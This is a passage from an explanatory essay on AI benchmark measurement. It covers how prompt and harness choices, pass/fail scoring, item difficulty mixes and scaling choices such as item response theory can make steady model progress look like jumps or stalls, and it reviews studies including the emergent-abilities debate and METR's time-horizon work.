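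Mixtral-8x7b beat llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points in the grid's reference configuration and stayed ahead in all the others, but the method still attributes the whole gap to unstable items and the order to the harness. Counting how often the order reverses is more informative. The order of qwen3-32b and qwen3-4b, which were 5.2 points apart, reversed in one configuration of 26, while that of two other neighbours, 4.8 points apart, reversed in 12.

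We should expect the items that best separate models to be less stable than most. An item separates two models best when its difficulty lies between their abilities, and models are often unsure about such items, so a different format can change the answer. In Parupudi's data, the 100 items that best separated strong models from weak ones were unstable for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for all items. Shortened benchmarks that keep only the most informative items may therefore be more sensitive to the harness.

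The way answers are read also exaggerates the range. Models had eight tokens for their reply, and the program marked any reply it couldn't parse as wrong. It also converted replies to capitals before looking for a letter from A to D, so it could mistake the word "a" for option A. Parupudi recorded how often replies were unreadable but didn't separate them from wrong answers in the analysis, so we can't tell how much of the range comes from failures to follow the format. Likelihood scoring, which suits chat models less well, dropped gemma4-31b from first place to ninth and tenth. With only the 18 configurations that use lettered options, its range shrinks from 58 points to about 14.

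Another flaw is that the correct answer always came first in TruthfulQA's reference order. Without that benchmark, three models instead of four won at least one configuration, and the main results held. The paper is a preprint by one author, who published the result for every item so that others can repeat the analysis. It doesn't cover the largest commercial models, written answers, code or agents. Its strongest evidence is the effect of switching from letters to digits: qwen3-14b won all six digit configurations by at least 91 items.

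### Are reasoning models less sensitive?

No model in the grid had a chance to reason before answering. Reasoning models usually separate their intermediate steps from the final answer, which should make the answer easier to read and less dependent on the prompt's format.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three prompts: a bare question, a long set of instructions from an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, but scores that close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to show any effect. The two smallest models scored about 57% and 63%, and their averages still varied by only 1.3 and 1.5 points across the prompts. On a shorter test of 77 questions, one of these small models had scored 53%, 60% and 70% with the three prompts,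 but this apparently significant effect disappeared on the larger set. Shuffling the options also had no meaningful effect. Turning off the thinking phase lowered frontier models' scores by up to 8 points, so the reasoning setting can matter more than the wording.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, found a similar pattern on seven benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation framework from Stanford. They compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives, three of which asked for step-by-step reasoning or searched automatically for better instructions and examples. Picking the best prompt for each model raised scores by an average of 6 points and changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. The reasoning model o3-mini gained 2.3 points and the small Qwen3 4B gained 12.6. Most of the improvement came from asking for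 step-by-step reasoning, which o3-mini does anyway. These gains are slightly too high, because the team picked the best prompt using the same scores it reports.

Reasoning doesn't remove every kind of sensitivity. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, its loss from typos and similar errors fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Most of their changes lowered GPT-5's score more than Claude's, but they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

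*DelegationBench* (2026) measures how often models choose to act on their own instead of asking first, using the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats. Between formats, the rate of acting shifted by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that repeated their answers more consistently also shifted less. These decisions have no single correct answer, so the figures don't translate directly into accuracy, but they show that current models still vary widely in their sensitivity to format.

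### What the offset does to a series

The offset that a prompt or scoring program causes in a model's score persists from run to run. A successor to Phi-4 that followed the JSON instruction could gain tens of points on a science test without knowing any more science. The model would have improved at following instructions, but a reader of the benchmark series would mistake the gain for a jump in scientific ability.

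An offset can also belong to a version of the harness. Suppose HELM's testers had used the standard prompt for GPT-4o and then switched to step-by-step reasoning for every later model. The averages that Aali and colleagues report allow us to calculate the increments:

| Change from GPT-4o to | Standard prompt for both | Step-by-step prompt for both | Prompt switched in between |
|---|---|---|---|
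| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | −1.7 | +3.0 |
| o3-mini | +9.9 | +7.0 | +11.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.8 | +3.7 | +8.4 |

Switching prompts turns Llama's deficit into a gain and more than doubles Claude's gain. The effect appears once in the series, between the last model tested with the old prompt and the first tested with the new one. All later scores stay higher, so the increments after the switch look normal.

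This makes a switch harder to recognise than a lucky run, because no low increment follows a switch. In the hypothetical benchmark from the first section, the increments averaged 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1. A one-off harness gain of 6 points would produce an increment of about 8. Random error alone would produce an increment at least that large only about once in 430 releases. Over thirty increments, the standard deviation would rise only from 2.1 to about 2.4, but the largest increment would look like strong evidence for a heavy tail.

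If the harness changed, models from every developer should gain on the same date, and older models should gain too when testers rerun them. As with the repairs to Terminal-Bench, the size of the gain varies by model. In the HELM data, the switch to step-by-step reasoning added 1.8 points to o3-mini's score and 11.2 to Qwen3 4B's. The average gain for the six models was 5.7 points, and subtracting it from every new score would leave o3-mini about 4 points too low and Qwen3 4B about 5.5 points too high.

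Developers can also introduce an offset by choosing the prompt for their own model. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for comparison, on 11 tasks with about 40 plausible prompts per task. Most models' published scores were above their median score across these prompts. bge-large moved from fifth to third place when it used its best prompts and the other models kept their default prompts. If developers put more effort into choosing prompts with each release, progress will look faster than it is.

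## When does pass/fail scoring turn smooth improvement into an apparent jump?

A change of prompt or harness shifts a score through the offset h. Thresholded scoring, which gives credit only when a whole answer or task passes, acts through f, the function that converts ability into a score. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake means failure. If the steps are independent,

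pass rate = p^L

With L = 50 steps, a model with a per-step success rate of p = 0.90 passes 0.5% of the time, and a model with p = 0.99 passes 60% of the time. The per-step success rates differ by nine percentage points, but someone who saw only the pass rates would think a new ability had appeared.

The pass rate stays below 3% until p reaches about 0.93, then climbs more and more steeply to 100% at p = 1. If testers instead give partial credit for each correct step, the average score is p itself, so it rises in a straight line as p increases. The slope of the pass/fail curve is L × p^(L−1), which is about 0.3 at p = 0.90 and 31 at p = 0.99, so the same small gain in p raises the pass rate about a hundred times as much at 0.99 as at 0.90.

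Here is a hypothetical benchmark of 50-step tasks on which every release halves the error rate per step:

| Release | Error rate per step | Score with partial credit | Pass/fail score | Increment in pass/fail score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.02% | |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 1.5% | +1.5 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 13.0% | +11.4 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 36.4% | +23.4 |
| 5 | 1% | 99% | 60.5% | +24.1 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 77.8% | +17.3 |

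The increments in the pass/fail score have a standard deviation of about 9 points, although progress is perfectly regular. Partial credit distorts progress in the opposite direction, because its increments shrink from 8 points to 0.5 and look like a slowdown. The logits that Erdil and Sevilla used don't give even steps either, with increments of 4.6, 2.3, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8.

The scale that does straighten this series is the negative logarithm of the pass rate:

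−ln(pass rate) = L × (−ln p) ≈ L × error rate per step

The expected number of mistakes per task falls from roughly 8.7 to 4.2, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. Each time it halves, the new pass rate is the square root of the old one, a gain of at most 25 percentage points (from 25% to 50%). So pass/fail scoring has a limited effect when error rates fall steadily. A score that goes from 1% to 60% in one release implies that the error rate fell ninefold.

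The formula depends heavily on the steps being independent. If a model with p = 0.90 makes mistakes independently at each step, it passes 0.5% of 50-step tasks. If it gets every step wrong in one attempt out of ten and every step right in the other nine, p is still 0.90 but the pass rate is 90%.

Small test sets make the rise look more abrupt. A model with a true pass rate of 0.5% will score zero on a 100-item test about 60% of the time, and readers may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

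### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then scored far above chance. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

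Their main claim was that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of broadly the same design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

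Wei and colleagues had already warned that requiring an exact match on a long answer could disguise gradual improvement. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, they also measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct text. Loss improved even among small models that still scored near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and not a chain of steps. Still, some of their examples fit the formula. Three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions, which have longer answers, emerged at 175 billion.

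Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps look abrupt because of the researcher's choice of metric. In their model, the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly. Exact-match scoring then turns p into p^L for an answer of L tokens. They tested this explanation in three ways.

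Schaeffer and colleagues started with arithmetic, testing four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose suddenly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, remove or replace to reach the correct answer. The improvement became gradual, and only the change in scoring could explain the difference. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts for an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p.

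Schaeffer and colleagues also found that emergence appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. Two of these, exact match and the multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. The multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and none otherwise. The 92% is weak evidence by itself, since it also depends on how many tasks use those metrics. For a more direct test, they used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. They took the tasks on which LaMDA had shown emergence under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and the sudden rises disappeared.

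Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct small photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen threshold rose abruptly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified a whole sequence correctly. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created the ones reported in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their criticism applies to the earlier claims.

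### Does a smooth metric settle the question?

One reply is that people often care about success on the whole task. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height improves steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and that success is real even though the underlying improvement is gradual. The post adds that for many real tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler parts before someone has solved it, so there may be no partial score to track.

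Critics also object that the smooth metric is chosen after the fact. Any rising curve becomes a straight line on some scale, so a smooth plot of past results is weak evidence that anyone could have foreseen the rise. In this case, the scales already existed. Glenn Brier published his score in 1950, and BIG-Bench already included it. But a smooth metric is useful to a forecaster only if it predicts the next pass rate. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to critics of emergence, Wei still lists the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models as a reason to pay attention to it.

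The formula shows why the pass rate is hard to predict even when p improves smoothly. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to have p = 0.98, give or take 0.01. On 50-step tasks, the pass rate could then be anywhere from 22% to 60%. Even a precise forecast of p therefore leaves the pass rate very uncertain, and more so if the forecaster is also unsure of L or of how mistakes cluster.

Some abilities also appear abruptly on continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of size. On eight of the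 12 tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The probability of the correct answer started to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but this didn't mean that the models knew any answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

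(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and before the threshold the models did no better than that. Confident guesses get a worse score than 0.75, so a model can improve simply by learning to spread its probabilities evenly. LaMDA's smooth curves could in principle contain some improvement of this kind, so a continuous metric needs a comparison with guessing.

Improvement starts at the threshold that Du and colleagues found, and scores climb gradually beyond it, so a series of models released at short intervals would show a stall followed by a steady rise. Du and colleagues used a single training mixture and applied the continuous metrics to only two of the four tests. The mirage argument claimed only that apparent unpredictability can vanish with a change of metric, and on MMLU and C-Eval the unpredictability remained. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, the argument never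 ruled out nonlinear metrics.

### Chance and practice in training

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on tasks such as addition, using hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random starting point and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly as the models grew, but anyone who trained only one model per size could see a jump when an unsuccessful run was followed by a successful one at a larger size.

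Zhao, Qin and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in the answer. Each run had either learned the skill or failed to learn it, so pass/fail scoring had not created the jump. There was also a true threshold. No single-layer model learned the longer additions, however wide it was, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

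They found the same two groups on MMLU. They took the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last layer, and continued training it on news articles mixed with MMLU's practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% (chance) or above |
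| More than 20% | All runs around chance or above |

Runs that scored near 0% had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the jump here is mostly an improvement in following instructions. A larger version of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored at or above chance in every run with 10% practice questions.

Training on practice questions therefore had an effect similar to using a larger model. A developer who adds material resembling a benchmark to the training data could produce a jump that readers would credit to scale or a general advance. We can't infer from this experiment how large the effect is for commercial models, because the models tested were small and were partly relearning what the researchers had erased.

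*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines the internals of models as they train on simple tasks such as copying a string. The abilities appeared abruptly as the model learned a particular attention pattern, a way of linking each token to relevant earlier ones, and the timing varied with the model's starting point. Larger models acquired the abilities more often and earlier. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes such transitions during training as well established. Its strongest evidence is grokking, in which a model performs poorly on new examples for a long time and then suddenly does well.

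These experiments show that a model can acquire a single skill abruptly. They provide less evidence about benchmark series, which compare finished models and usually test many skills at once.

### From steps to hours

The same formula applies to agents if we replace the number of steps with the length of the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures length by the time a skilled person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

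success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Ord calls h the half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. The reasoning is the same as for p^L. A two-hour task is two one-hour tasks in a row, and the agent must succeed at both, so doubling the length squares the success rate. It doesn't matter how finely we divide the task.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model also predicts that the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a minute.

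*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It notes that these puzzles often depend on one correct insight rather than a long sequence of error-free steps, so even a good fit wouldn't prove the mechanism is right.

Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change as a task goes on:

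success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's original model when k = 1, and the failure rate declines as a task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

We can use both versions to calculate scores on a hypothetical benchmark of eight-hour tasks while the time horizon keeps doubling:

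| 50% time horizon | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 9% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% | 63% |
| 32 hours | 84% | 74% |

With k = 1, the score goes from almost zero to 50% in three doublings. At the pace METR reported in 2025, one doubling every seven months, that takes 21 months. With k = 0.6, the score also rises unevenly, but no doubling adds more than 15 points.

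We can't tell from the shape of the curve whether agents become more reliable as they work. Ord noted in 2025 that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average failure rate appears to decline even when the rate is constant within each task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a success curve like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can, under certain assumptions. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. If the rate declines within tasks, that chance equals the success rate on a task more than twice as long.

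For five frontier models in METR's first data release, the equivalent length was less than double, which is evidence against the failure rate declining during a task. This result assumes that runs are independent, and in a later release it depended on how METR had obtained the human times. For a benchmark series, which explanation is right matters less than the shape of the curve, because both predict the same scores if each new model cuts failure rates by the same factor on all tasks.

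The assumption of independence has less support. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 attempts at tasks in four length groups. The average success rate was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. The paper reports that for most models, success declined faster than a constant failure rate would predict, and attributes this to agents persisting in early mistakes. But if any mistake is fatal, clustering mistakes in the same attempts leaves more attempts free of them, which should slow the decline. A constant failure rate also doesn't explain why success stopped falling between long and very long tasks. It seems more likely that the groups differed in more than length.

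### How to test an apparent jump

A first check is to take the negative logarithm of each score. If three successive models score 13%, 36% and 60%, the values are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, so each model makes about half as many fatal mistakes as the one before, and the final 24-point rise fits that trend. If the third model had scored 85%, the value would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.16. Thresholding can't explain that sixfold improvement in a series that usually improves twofold.

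This calculation is sensitive to chance at very low scores. With 100 items, the difference between one pass and three could easily be chance, but it changes the value from 4.6 to 3.5. Testers should add more items before concluding from a score of zero that the true pass rate is zero. On multiple-choice tests, they should first subtract the score expected from guessing. Scores on a benchmark that mixes short and long tasks will rise more gradually than p^L, so a step should be compared with earlier steps in the same series, not with a theoretical curve.

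If the step still looks unusual, the next check is to rescore the saved outputs with a measure that gives partial credit, ideally one chosen before anyone saw the new result. The comparison should include the score from guessing. If the partial-credit measure continues on its earlier trend, pass/fail scoring probably produced the jump. If it bends at the same model, the cause lies elsewhere. The developer may have trained on similar tasks, the harness may have changed, or the model may have learned something new. The best evidence comes from the next release. If a partial-credit trend fixed before that release predicts its pass rate, the earlier jump was foreseeable too.

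### When a thresholded jump is a real event

Even when this test shows that an apparent jump was smooth progress, the change can still affect what people are able to do. If one mistake in a 50-step data migration corrupts the records and nobody is checking, a company can't use the 49 correct steps. If an agent passed 0.5% of the time, the company would still need its staff to do the migrations. At 60%, it might let the agent try first and have people redo the failures, and at 99% it might stop checking most of the results. The agent's error rate per step falls steadily, but the company changes how much work it hands over only at particular pass rates.

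Where those points are depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. When a computer can check the result, as with a formal mathematical proof, a model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt can try 200 times. If the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so it becomes useful well before its single-attempt score rises. The repeated software repairs in the second section suggest that assuming independence is optimistic, because a model fails some tasks however often it tries.

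If the first mistake sets off an alarm, an intruder has only one attempt. For a 50-step break-in of that kind, the rise in the success rate from 0.5% to 60% is a real increase in danger, even though a forecaster tracking the error rate per step could have predicted it.

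## How does the mix of easy and hard items shape a progress curve?

The formula p^L describes tasks that all have the same number of steps. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, and the mix also affects the score. Models that improve steadily can appear to surge, stall and surge again if a benchmark has many easy items, many hard ones and few in between.

### From an exam to a curve

Suppose two students take different maths exams. One scores 80% on an easy paper and the other scores 60% on a hard one, so we can't tell from the percentages who is better at maths. If the papers share some questions, we can use those to work out how much harder the second paper is, and then compare the students. Item response theory does this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, on the same scale.

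The first section gave its S-shaped curve for the score on a whole benchmark. The two-parameter logistic model applies the same curve to a single item:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the slope, known as the item's discrimination. With a = 2, someone one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and someone one unit below it 12%. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%. In logits the model is a straight line:

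logit of success = a(θ − b)

Each extra unit of ability therefore adds a to the logit, which for a = 2 multiplies the odds of success by 7.4.

A benchmark score is the average of these probabilities over all items, so its slope is the average of the items' slopes:

slope of the score = (1/N) × sum of aᵢPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

The product P(1 − P) is largest when ability equals difficulty. With a = 2, an item at the model's ability level contributes 14 times as much to the slope as one two units easier or harder. The score therefore rises quickly only while many items have difficulties near the model's current ability.

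Here are three hypothetical benchmarks, all with a = 2, and a series of models whose ability rises by one unit at a time:

| Ability | Half the items at difficulty 0, half at 4 | All items at difficulty 2 | Items spread evenly from −3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 0 | 25% | 2% | 30% |
| 1 | 44% | 12% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 88% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% | 70% |
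| 5 | 94% | 99.8% | 80% |

On the first benchmark, the score gains 19 points twice, then 6 points twice, then 19 points twice again, which readers would see as a surge, a stall and a second surge. On the second, two consecutive gains of 38 points would look like a sudden jump between two quiet periods. Only the benchmark with evenly spread items shows the steady improvement that actually took place.

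The stall also makes ability harder to estimate. If the first benchmark has 500 items, the rerun formula from the second section gives a standard error of 1.6 points at ability 0 and 0.6 points at ability 2, in the gap where a model solves nearly all the easy items and fails nearly all the hard ones. But the curve is so flat there that 0.6 points corresponds to 0.17 units of ability, almost three times the uncertainty at ability 0 (0.06 units).

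Benchmark designers seldom know in advance how hard their items will be for models, because some problems that are hard for people are easy for models. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) uses FrontierMath as an example. The first three tiers of FrontierMath have 300 problems, so a 20-point rise means 60 newly solved problems. The rise may come from a new training method that improved mathematical ability in general, or from one new skill that 60 similar problems required. The score is the same either way, so we can only tell which happened by looking at which problems the model solved.

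### How 38 benchmarks become one scale

Many benchmarks don't publish results for individual items, so Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. They treat each benchmark as a single item, with its average score in place of the probability of success and its slope in place of discrimination.

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a school maths competition, and 19% on FrontierMath. This gap is evidence of how much harder FrontierMath is. With scores from many models that took more than one test, we can place a weak model tested only on the school problems and a strong one tested only on FrontierMath on the same scale.

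The fit has 255 unknowns: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Scores are available for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues fit the predicted scores to the reported ones by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. They leave out models with three or fewer scores to ensure enough overlap.

Two of the unknowns can be set by convention, because the predictions stay the same if we add the same constant to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore give WinoGrande, a test of using common sense to work out what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has 2.65.

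The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation with a different fitting method. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it is now a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so their values have no uncertainty, and the published interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

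Ho and colleagues tested the scale by repeating the fit 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. In 95% of cases, the estimated rate of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the 0.55 from the full set. They also compared benchmarks that AI developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this is weak evidence that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report.

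### What one curve per benchmark leaves out

Treating a benchmark as one item assumes that its score follows a single S-curve, but the first benchmark in the table above follows two. If we knew only its average scores and fitted one logistic curve, scaled so that the total rise in ability was correctly six units, we would estimate gains of 1.8, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8 units, although every true gain was 1. The logistic curve corrects for the flattening near 0% and 100%, but a stall in the middle of the score range still appears as a stall in estimated ability. Combining many benchmarks reduces this error if their gaps in item difficulty fall at different ability levels.

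Using average scores also makes the result depend on how designers group items into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the items would be the same.

Slope and difficulty are hard to separate on new benchmarks because most models score close to zero, where the curve is flat. Suppose two models with capabilities 1 and 2 score 2% and 5% on a new 100-item test. The logistic curve through those points puts the test's difficulty at 5.1. If the second model had got two more answers right by luck, it would have scored 7%, and the estimated difficulty would have been 4.0. That change is larger than the one-unit distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

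Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The first model to do well on such a benchmark could then be rated too highly, and part of its apparent jump would disappear in a later fit with more scores. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that each update fits all the data again, so estimates can change even for models without new results.

A single number for ability ignores models' specialities. If ability had only one dimension, a model that did better on easy items should also do better on hard ones. In December 2025, Lizka found two Gemini 3 models that did not fit this pattern. One solved about 60% of FrontierMath's first three tiers and 5% of the harder fourth, while the other solved about 40% and 20%. The fourth tier has only a few dozen problems, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same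 data as theirs, in which a second dimension captured the Claude models' typical strength in coding and weakness in vision and maths.

In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to measure several dimensions at once because adding human test-takers to the index had made a single scale hard to defend. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers gave each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark a weight for each ability. The resulting axes roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, science, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests.

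This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the test-taker and benchmark pairs had scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, which changed some forecasts by years. Because the fit assumes that releases tend to improve, it is also poor evidence that progress is steady.

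The *ADELE technical blog* objects to reducing existing scores to any small number of dimensions. It argues that the benchmarks in such analyses mostly cover reasoning and maths, and that if models had only one to three underlying abilities, their performance would be less uneven than it is. It proposes defining a set of abilities in advance and measuring each one. This would make it easier to see which ability had jumped, but someone would still have to decide how to combine the measurements into an overall figure.

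### Why the size of a jump depends on the scale

The choices of zero and unit do no harm, because they don't affect the ratio between two gains. Temperatures work the same way: a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Stretching the scale unevenly is a different matter, and test scores alone can't rule it out. With a = 1, let S = exp(θ) and T = exp(b). The logistic model then becomes

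probability of success = S / (S + T)

The two formulas give the same probability for every model on every item, so we can't use test results to choose between them. If θ rises by one unit a year, S multiplies by about 2.7 a year, so the same progress is linear in θ and exponential in S. We could also replace θ with any strictly increasing function of θ, as long as we changed the curve's formula to match.

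The θ scale comes from requiring every item to have a logistic curve that differs from the others only in position and steepness. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) explains that if we assume only that a more capable model does at least as well on every item, the scores determine the order of the models but nothing about the distances between them.

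In the logistic model, the distance between easy and hard items comes from partial success, such as the 12% of hard items that a model with an ability of 3 solves. If every item instead had a sharp threshold, so that models above it always succeeded and models below it always failed, every model with an ability between 0 and 4 would score exactly 50% on the two-cluster benchmark. We would know that the hard items were harder, but not by how much.

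We can see the effect with real models by using the values that Ho and colleagues estimated. They also found that capability predicts METR's time horizon well (R² = 0.85) through the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58), which gives minutes. The last row of this table applies the logistic formula to an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1:

| Scale | GPT-4 | o1-mini (high) | GPT-5 (high) | First gain | Second gain |
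|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated capability | 1.60 | 2.16 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Predicted time horizon | 4 min | 30 min | 181 min | 26 min | 151 min |
| Expected score on an easy benchmark | 83.2% | 89.7% | 93.4% | 6.5 points | 3.7 points |

The models rank in the same order in every row. The first gain is slightly larger than the second on the capability scale, almost twice as large on the easy benchmark, and about a sixth as large in minutes.

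The choice of curve matters even without such a drastic change. Ho and colleagues also fitted a clipped linear curve, which rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, and the logistic curve explained 86.4%, so the two fit the data about equally well. But on a clipped linear curve, going from 88% to 95% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 57%, while on a logistic curve it takes more than three times as much. Whether a late rise on a nearly saturated benchmark counts as a jump can therefore depend on which curve is used.

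Lewis expects the choice of curve to affect mostly fine detail, such as the gap between two neighbouring releases, rather than the broad picture. He found a correlation of 0.97 between the index and the models' simple rank order. That is reassuring about the long trend, but finding jumps depends on the gaps between neighbouring releases.

### Is there a good y-axis?

Lewis uses these points to argue that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no known scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement. He says a benchmark score may be a distorted measure of the skill the benchmark tests, and that skill may be a distorted measure of what we care about. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better.

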